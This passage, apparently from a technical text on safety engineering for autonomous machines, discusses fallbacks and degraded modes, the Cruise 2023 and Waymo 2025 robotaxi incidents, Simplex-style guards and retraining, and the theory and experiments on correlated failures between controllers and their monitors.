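Delay limits how much a language model can help with recovery. If choosing a recovery took as long as GPT-4o's 14-second video check, a robot arm could hold still while it waited, but a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 200 metres. A faster component would first have to bring the car into a state where it could wait.

In degraded operation, a system gives up part of its task. A car with a dirty camera might drive more slowly, or finish its current trip and accept no more passengers. This requires a correct diagnosis of what has failed, and remaining parts that are good enough for the reduced task. If the brakes still work, halving the example car's speed from 15 to 7.5 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 18.75 to 4.7 metres.

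Human help requires a working communication link, a person who is free to answer, and enough information for that person to judge the situation. A quick answer can preserve most of a trip. The machine also has to be safe while it waits, so a car often has to stop before it can get help. In the idealised fault-tolerant component model, the request is a failure exception. The car passes the problem to the organisation that operates it, which needs its own way of handling it.

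A controlled stop abandons the task, at least temporarily. It requires brakes, usually some steering, and a place where a stationary machine does no harm.

### What a fallback needs

A fallback needs enough time, enough control authority (the physical ability to change what the machine is doing), working sensors, and a final state that is safe where the machine is. A machine still in its recoverable set has enough time and control authority by definition.

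A fallback may have very limited control over the system. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes and has to keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. An excessive dose can push glucose dangerously low, and the device can't remove insulin from the body. The fallback can only turn off the pump, so the guard has to block an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

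Turning off the pump isn't a safe final state either. The researchers count a state as recoverable if glucose will not fall below the safe range once the pump is off, but they set no upper limit on glucose. A patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin indefinitely, so some controller has to resume treatment.

The choice of final state also affects which sensors a fallback needs. A car needs little more than brakes and steering to stop in its lane. Pulling over to the kerb usually leaves the car in a better place, but the car must know where the kerb is and whether anyone is in the way. If the alarm came from a perception failure, the car may not have that information.

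### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, a fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from SAE J3016, an industry document that defines the vocabulary of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading. J3016 describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and safety is outside the document's stated scope.

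Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, sorted malfunctions into five degraded states according to how well the car could still drive, and listed the states in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| State | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full; the car only needs servicing | Continue until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Can drive and can still fall back, despite a fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, with stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
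| 3 | Reduced performance | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the primary driving function lost, secondary one available | Slow down gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections |
| 5 | Primary driving function lost completely | Stop quickly in the current lane |

In states 3 to 5, the car stops with its hazard lights flashing and waits for staff to collect it. As more of the car fails, it has to stop in worse places because it can no longer safely reach better ones. In state 5, it may stop in the middle of traffic. The scheme relies on a correct diagnosis, because if the diagnosis overstates the car's remaining abilities, the car may attempt a manoeuvre it can't carry out safely.

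### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal and stopped in a traffic lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the recorded data for Cruise, which published a redacted version of the analysis in its filing.

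Exponent concluded that the robotaxi may not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. To avoid her, it would have had to begin braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the braking command about half a second after she landed. Koopman argues that it could have reacted earlier, because it was tracking both her and the Nissan and had predicted paths consistent with a collision between them. The software considered only whether those paths conflicted with the robotaxi's own.

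The robotaxi's response to the impact depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software worked out from the last tracked position of the object. By then the pedestrian was so close that the lidars used for tracking could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

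| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to reach its chosen stopping place |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

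The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. When it first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. However, the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the car's map, so the software rejected the location and the car left a stable stop to look for another.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software classified the pedestrian inconsistently, but this did not affect the response, because after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The fallback had enough time and control authority but lacked accurate information about the space next to and underneath the car.

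A check on wheel rotation ended the dragging, though it gave no information about a pedestrian. Koopman notes that without this check the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. He also objects to Exponent calling the response an immediate stop, because the degraded state made the car slow down gradually. The stop took three seconds, whereas the example car, braking at 6 m/s², would stop from 7.7 mph in about 0.6 seconds.

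Staying still after the first stop would probably have been the best remedy. The car moved off again after about a twentieth of a second, and the remote staff connected only when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car had enough recent information to suggest that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, and that it should have needed the remote staff's permission to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Exponent similarly says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a little longer, which is a minor drawback after a collision with a pedestrian.

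### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Remote confirmation caused its own problems two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for answers and added to the congestion.

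Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and found them effective in smaller outages. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a later city hearing that the cars at first simply drove through the dark intersections. As the cars encountered more dark intersections towards the evening, their requests overloaded the system.

A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 staff each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute. If a power cut raises this to 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person. If the cars asked for confirmation half as often, they would send 12.5 requests a minute and no lasting queue would form. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send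 no new requests, but by then much of the fleet may be standing in intersections.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo later told a state regulator stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

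Waymo's hotline for emergency services to report such obstructions was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes. Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and a car that loses its connection can't get remote help even if staff are available.

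Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately. Bloomfield and Rushby define a "system failure" as one that arises from interactions among components that are each working correctly, and they note that such failures often occur because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The power cut fits this description fairly well. Stopping to wait for an answer is a reasonable fallback for one car, but the system here also included the rest of the fleet, the remote staff and the city's emergency services.

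Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but Waymo could still have too few staff for a surge with a different cause. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

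A fleet-wide monitor would probably help as well. It could track the queue's length and stop new trips before the staff fall behind. On the day, Waymo was still operating at 4 p.m. and paused its service at 6 p.m. It then told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. After Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock, during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Lurie asked California for statewide standards on robotaxis in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

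A rule that a car must always wait for confirmation, or never wait, would be wrong in one of these two cases. After hitting a pedestrian, a car should stay where it is until someone has confirmed that it can move safely, because moving may kill her. At a traffic light that is out, a car that can cross safely should do so, because waiting delays everyone behind it.

### Returning control to the primary controller

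Once the danger has passed, the primary controller can take over again. In the original Simplex architecture, if the primary controller proposed an unrecoverable command, the guard disabled the controller until a person switched it back on. This is simple and cautious, but a robot far from its operators could be out of action for a long time.

Automatically returning control to the primary controller can cause rapid switching. Suppose a drone has to stay at least 5 metres from a fence and moves 0.1 metres per control period of a tenth of a second. At 5 metres, the primary controller tries to move closer, so the fallback moves the drone back to 5.1 metres. If the primary controller then regains control, it returns the drone to 5 metres and the fallback takes over again. Control switches ten times a second, and the drone jitters beside the fence and makes no progress, which could also wear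 out its motors. If the primary controller regains control only at 7 metres, control switches about once every two seconds.

SOTER, a framework for programming safe robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), switches from the primary controller to the fallback and back again. As Phan and colleagues describe it, SOTER returns control only if the machine will be safe for the next two time steps whatever the primary controller does. For the example car, this could mean checking that the fallback can still stop the car after two time steps of full acceleration. At 15 m/s, the obstacle would have to be at least 23.3 metres away, compared with the 21.0 metres at which the fallback takes over. Phan and colleagues consider this rule conservative because it ignores how the primary controller is likely to behave, but engineers would not need to change it after retraining the controller.

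Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues' own design, has two possible rules for returning control to the primary controller. The guard can simulate the primary controller for a number of periods and return control if none of its commands would trigger another switch. In the car example, 21.75 metres would be enough to return control if a two-period simulation showed that the controller would only hold the car's speed. Or the guard can wait until the machine is a certain distance from the switching boundary. Neither rule weakens the safety guarantee, because the guard still checks every command after the return.

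Phan and colleagues used the distance rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance includes 0.2 metres for braking, a safety distance of 0.2 metres, and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. The primary controller regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so the fallback will not be needed again for at least four periods.

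The rover's fallback first stops the rover, then turns it in a random safe direction and drives until there is enough room to hand back control. Braking alone would never create that room. The fallback needs working distance sensors for this manoeuvre, but no information about the rover's destination.

### Retraining while the fallback is in control

An unchanged primary controller may soon repeat its mistake. Neural Simplex therefore retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network still proposes a command in each period, but the software simulates the command's effect instead of sending it to the machine. The software gives the network a large penalty if the command was unrecoverable, and otherwise a reward based on performance. Training the network on the fallback's commands would be simpler but teach it to imitate a controller that is safe but not very good at the task.

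An experiment by Phan and colleagues with a simulated pendulum supports the use of penalties when training behind a shield. For some networks, they replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained only on the replacement. For others, they penalised the unrecoverable command and ended the attempt safely. They then tested each network without a shield from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained only on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every test, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised networks completed all 1,000 tests of 500 steps.

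The fallback took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 simulated trips. It was in control for 70,974 periods in total, about 16 seconds per affected trip, and the software updated the network once in each of these periods. Phan and colleagues then tested different versions of the network, without the guard, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
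|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining reduced unsafe trips by 92 percent. Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped much less, probably because few of those samples came from situations where the network made mistakes. However, progress during retraining was uneven, with more trips running out of time after 20,000 and 50,000 updates than before retraining. All the training and tests used the same 12 obstacles in the same places, so the figures do not measure how well the retrained network would handle a new environment.

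For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the guard, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained network never did. A network that starts this badly is easy to improve, so the result is weak evidence of how much a well-trained controller would gain. In both cases the software also had an accurate model for simulating the rejected commands. If the model of a real patient were wrong, the network could learn from wrong predictions.

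### When the fallback does more harm than the alarm warrants

Because a fallback can itself cause harm, a machine should not always respond to an alarm with the strongest fallback available. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, H the harm that a correct alarm warns of, s the share of that harm that the fallback prevents, and F the harm that the fallback causes each time it runs. Using the fallback reduces the expected harm if

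p × s × H > F.

Most alarms can be false even with a good monitor. Suppose a car is in danger at one in 1,000 intersections. Its monitor detects 90 percent of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. Only about 1.8 percent of its alarms are correct. If H is 100 and the fallback prevents 80 percent of the harm, stopping is worthwhile when F is below about 1.4.

On a quiet street, F might be 0.5, and the car should stop at every alarm. During a power cut, when the stopped car may block a fire truck, F might be 20, and stopping would make sense only if at least 25 percent of the alarms were correct. The alarm threshold that suits the quiet street would be much too sensitive for the power cut. F also depends on what other cars are doing, because one stopped car leaves room to pass but six may block the intersection. A car can't estimate F from its own sensors alone,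 so the operator has to supply the information or change the response for the whole fleet.

A milder response can make false alarms less disruptive. The car could brake gently at the first alarm, instead of stopping fully, and check again in the next control period. If the alarm was a momentary sensor error, the passengers will hardly notice. If it was correct, the car has already begun to slow down but has also used part of its stopping distance. At 15 m/s, each extra period of 0.1 seconds uses up to 1.5 metres, so the car has room for a second check only if the first alarm comes early enough.

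## How likely two components are to fail together

A guard that rarely fails is of little use if it fails in the same situations as the primary controller. Suppose the controller fails on one of every 1,000 demands, the occasions on which a component has to act, and the guard also fails on one in 1,000. It is tempting to multiply these figures and conclude that both fail on one demand in a million. The correct calculation is

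P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(guard fails, given that the controller has failed).

If the guard fails on 10 percent of the demands where the controller fails, both fail on one demand in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. The earlier formula for the accident rate doesn't assume independence, because coverage is measured only on hazards that the controller creates. But using a miss rate measured in other situations brings that assumption back.

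Most of the theory comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification and a voter chooses the majority's output. The same mathematics applies to any two components that face the same demands, including a controller and its monitor, even though the monitor is not a second version of the controller.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

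Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They consider all the programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of their programs that would fail on x. Hiring a team then amounts to drawing a program at random, and two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

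P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure probability of a single program, and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives E[θ]², which leaves out Var(θ). Since a variance is never negative, two programs in this model fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if all inputs are equally hard.

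Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, with a failure probability of 0.1, and the rest are easy, with a failure probability of 0.00001. A single program fails with probability

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101.

Squaring this predicts about one joint failure in a million inputs. The model gives

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.00001² ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. About 99 percent of the first program's failures happen on hard inputs, where the second program fails one time in ten. So the second program reduces failures about tenfold, not a thousandfold.

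The formula describes the average over all pairs of programs the teams might have written. A particular pair may fail together much less often, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never do. But engineers can't assume they have such a pair.

Eckhardt and Lee also examined voting. They had no measurements of θ, so they made up a distribution that they considered realistic. In it, no program fails on about 99 percent of inputs, and between 1 and 10 percent of programs fail on the rest. A majority vote among five programs then fails about 100 times less often than a single program. If failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs under their distribution, compared with five if failures were independent.

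Adding programs can make the result worse. If 60 percent of all programs fail on some input, a majority of three randomly chosen programs will fail on it about 65 percent of the time. The same could happen to the Dependability Cage's Function Monitor, which also decides by majority.

### Different methods for different components

Engineers can try to make the hard inputs differ. In the nuclear industry, protection systems commonly use separate channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to such cases in 1989 by giving each development method its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The probability that both components fail is then

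P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

as Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, state the result. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be zero or negative, in which case the components fail together no more often than independence predicts.

In the example above, suppose each method still finds 1 percent of inputs hard, but not necessarily the same ones.

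| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 0% | 1 in 50 million |

Each component's own failure rate is the same in every row, so testing the components separately cannot show which row applies. Halving the overlap in hard inputs helps somewhat, but the large gains come only when the components share almost none.

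Engineers can estimate how often two components fail together by testing both on the same inputs, but this becomes impractical when joint failures are very rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that both fail on no more than one in 50 million inputs, they would need to test about 150 million inputs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that has to be this reliable.

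Debugging can also change how much the versions' failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. For example, two teams that use the same tests will tend to remove and miss the same failures.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They used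 different tests for each version so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults in all of them.

The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they had already tested extensively. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while about 127 would be expected if the versions failed independently at the same individual rates. A statistical test rejected independence, with a result about 100 standard deviations from the prediction. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

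Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. In another task, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked only one of these cases.

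A shared mistake didn't always cause joint failures. The cosine mistake made each affected version fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed together on only eight inputs. In the straight-line task, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The versions used different algorithms, so the same mistake affected different inputs.

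### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked the study. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that the students had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. They also pointed out that nobody had shown in a controlled experiment that a different process reduces joint failures.

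The critics also claimed that a UCLA study of six programs had produced different results. The UCLA researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that independence is a property of failures, so counting identical faults does not test it. In their own experiment, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs made both fail because the same inputs triggered them. The published UCLA papers contained no test of independence.

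Another complaint was that the Knight–Leveson specification, at six pages, left less room for diversity than the 64-page UCLA specification. Knight and Leveson argue the opposite, because the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, while theirs left these choices to the programmers.

Joseph objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if the failed versions agree on the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable output has failed too. This seems right for an aircraft's flight controls, but Joseph has a point about machines that can stop safely. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and switched the signals to red whenever the programs disagreed. Two different wrong answers would then stop the trains instead of risking a collision.

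The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs, and Kelly, one of the critics, took part. According to the reply, the researchers ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently. So it seems safe to say that developing programs independently does not ensure that they will fail independently. It remained unclear how much a better development process would help.

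Diversity still reduced failures in both experiments. In the Knight–Leveson data, voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from about 700 to 40 per million inputs, although independent failures would have reduced it to about one. In the NASA study, voting reduced it from about 6,000 to 200 per million. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, summarise such experiments as showing an average improvement of one or two orders of magnitude. Any particular pair may do better or worse than that average.

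### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities after all. The case comes from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. Its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

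Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it operates. Their argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system then fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect.
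3. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, but a hard demand can't put a fault into B.

For known values of the two probabilities, therefore,

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The formula has no covariance term because its second factor is the probability that B contains any fault, rather than B's failure rate. That probability can be interpreted as the share of channels that would contain a fault if the same development process produced many simple channels.

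B therefore needs different evidence from A. Engineers can estimate A's failure rate, down to about one in 10,000, from tests that represent real use. For B they need a precise specification of what counts as a critical failure, a proof that the design meets that specification, and tests without a single failure. If a test reveals a failure, engineers can no longer claim that B is perfect and have to replace it. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them.

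### The doubt that remains

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and one discovery can change beliefs about both. If A fails in testing, the assessors may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would make them doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C, the probability that a common cause makes the system fail on every demand. The bound becomes approximately

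C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause faults. With 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ lowers their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵. Improving them further would barely reduce the total unless the assessors can also justify a smaller C.

C has to cover design mistakes that affect both a component and its monitor, as an incident on an Airbus A340 shows. In February 2005, two engines flamed out on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks had calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and generated a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to discard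 that device's warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. The engineers had misjudged what makes a fuel computer healthy, and this mistake affected both the pumping and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety argument for the whole system, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel. A monitor that checks only whether the controller meets its own requirements will miss any mistake in those requirements.

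*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) handles dependent beliefs differently. Suppose assessors are 95 percent confident that A's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴. They can then be at least 85 percent confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸, because the chance that at least one of the two beliefs is wrong is at most 15 percent. This bound is far lower than 10⁻⁵, but it doesn't limit the failure rate if either belief is wrong. If that chance were 15 percent and the system then always failed, its expected failure rate would be about 15 percent.

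### Wrongful interventions

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down for no reason. Wrongful interventions by the two channels add up, because either channel can cause one alone. Littlewood and Rushby bound those of channel B by

(rate of wrongful interventions if B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect in this respect).

Perfection in this respect is a separate claim from never missing a hazard.

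Hazards can be missed only when there is a demand, but a guard can intervene wrongly at any time. Suppose a demand arises once a year, the system fails on 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, and each failure does 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.02 units a year. Suppose also that the guard has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, and that an imperfect guard would intervene wrongly ten times a year, doing one unit of harm each time. Wrongful interventions then add an expected 0.1 units a year, five times the harm from missed hazards, though the guard may still be worth having.

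Most guards on cars cannot plausibly be perfect in this respect, because a guard with imperfect sensors must sometimes brake for something harmless, as in the example of the plastic bag and the concrete block.

### What carries over to learned components

The Eckhardt–Lee formula does not depend on who or what produces the versions. If engineers train many neural networks with the same procedure but different random starting values, θ(x) can be the share of those networks that fail on input x. Rare or ambiguous inputs are likely to be hard for many of them, and researchers have measured correlated errors between learned models. The size of the effect in the Knight–Leveson experiment doesn't apply to neural networks, because it depended on one small program and the people who wrote it.

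*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have also made extra versions of ordinary programs cheap to produce, which has revived interest in N-version programming. But if a language model makes the same mistake every time it writes the program, θ(x) equals one on the affected inputs, and more versions from that model don't prevent those failures.

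An advantage of learned components is that engineers can often measure joint failures directly on large labelled test sets. If a network misses 1,000 of 100,000 pedestrians and its monitor fails to raise an alarm for 200 of those, both fail on 0.2 percent of pedestrians. This estimate does not assume that the two fail independently. However, it applies only to conditions like those in the test set, and it may no longer hold after retraining.

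Retraining a component can create new joint failures even if it improves the component's average accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues studied a network that classifies communication sessions as harmless or as attacks. Retraining raised its accuracy from 97.7 to 99 percent, but the network then misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously classified correctly. Such errors can become new joint failures if a second component also fails on the same inputs.

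In the Eckhardt–Lee model, inputs are also independent draws from a fixed distribution. Consecutive camera images show nearly the same scene, so a component that fails on one image will often fail on the next. And in a car, the controller's driving affects which scenes arise.

The Littlewood–Miller model supports using different sensors, training data and network designs for the controller and the monitor, as long as these differences change which inputs are hard for each component. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend such diversity but warn against assuming that it makes failures independent.

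The argument for a possibly perfect channel works well when channel A is the only learned one, because it requires A's failure rate but no knowledge of how A works. After retraining A, engineers have to measure that rate again. They can keep the same case for B only if B is perfect for every hazard that any version of A could create, which is as demanding as the condition that Wan and colleagues set for a guard that works with every controller.

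A learned monitor is a poor candidate for channel B. If it has ever missed an error in testing, it is certainly imperfect, so the second factor is one and the bound is no better than A's own failure rate. A monitor that catches 99 percent of errors may still be very useful, but the bound doesn't account for its detection rate. A network with no observed errors isn't a much better candidate, since Bloomfield and Rushby consider it currently infeasible to assure that a learned component is free of faults.

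The claim of perfection covers the design of the whole channel, including its sensors, so simple software is not enough either. A channel whose braking program is only a few lines long is still imperfect if its lidar can't detect some obstacle that the car may meet. The claim is much more plausible for the fenced-in drone, because its guard needs only a position and a boundary. If a car's guard has to recognise pedestrians, engineers must still estimate how often the controller and the guard fail together.

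## Where a controller and its monitor share blind spots

Separate components fail together when something they both depend on is wrong. A controller and its monitor may use the same sensors, the same local model, similar training data, labels from one source, or the same assumptions about where the machine will operate. Each of these can give them a shared blind spot, a kind of situation in which both fail without any sign of it.

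### Shared sensors

If a controller and its monitor use the same camera, mud on the lens affects both. Giving the monitor a different type of sensor avoids this problem, but that sensor may still perform poorly in the same conditions as the camera.

Bloomfield and colleagues found a shared blind spot when they tested a self-driving golf cart. Its safety monitor used a lidar to detect objects in the camera's blind spot and overrode the controller if one came too close. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle in that area or measured its distance inaccurately. The researchers had to move the obstacle before the lidar could trigger the brakes. The problem had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation, because the real equipment behaved differently from what they had assumed.

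### A correct rule with a wrong local model

A guard often relies on the model of the surroundings that the controller's own perception software builds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, is one example.

RSS turns common-sense rules into formulas that software can check before each movement. For example, a car must keep far enough behind the car in front to stop in time even if that car brakes hard. The required distance is

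vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate before responding, and b the braking rate it can be relied on to achieve. The car in front has speed w and brakes at up to c. The first three terms are the same as in the Simplex braking example, with the response time in place of the control period. The last term is the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

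Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The required distance is 16.5 metres. If the car in front is actually moving at 10 m/s, the required distance is 24.3 metres, but a guard whose local model still has it at 15 m/s will accept 16.5 metres.

If perception misses a pedestrian completely, the guard has no distance to check and detects no rule violations. A proof that the guard applies the rules correctly would still be valid.

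RSS also requires caution where visibility is limited, so a car passing a parked van has to allow for someone stepping out from behind it. This protects people in areas that the local model marks as hidden, but not a person in plain view whom perception has missed, because the local model marks that part of the road as visible and empty.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the same criticism of two other guards, Safety Force Field and REDriver, which checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. If such a guard shares the controller's local model, only an emergency backup with its own perception can protect a person missing from that model.

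### The Uber crash of March 2018

In the Uber crash, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, but its local model never represented her as a person crossing the road. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the timeline from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation.

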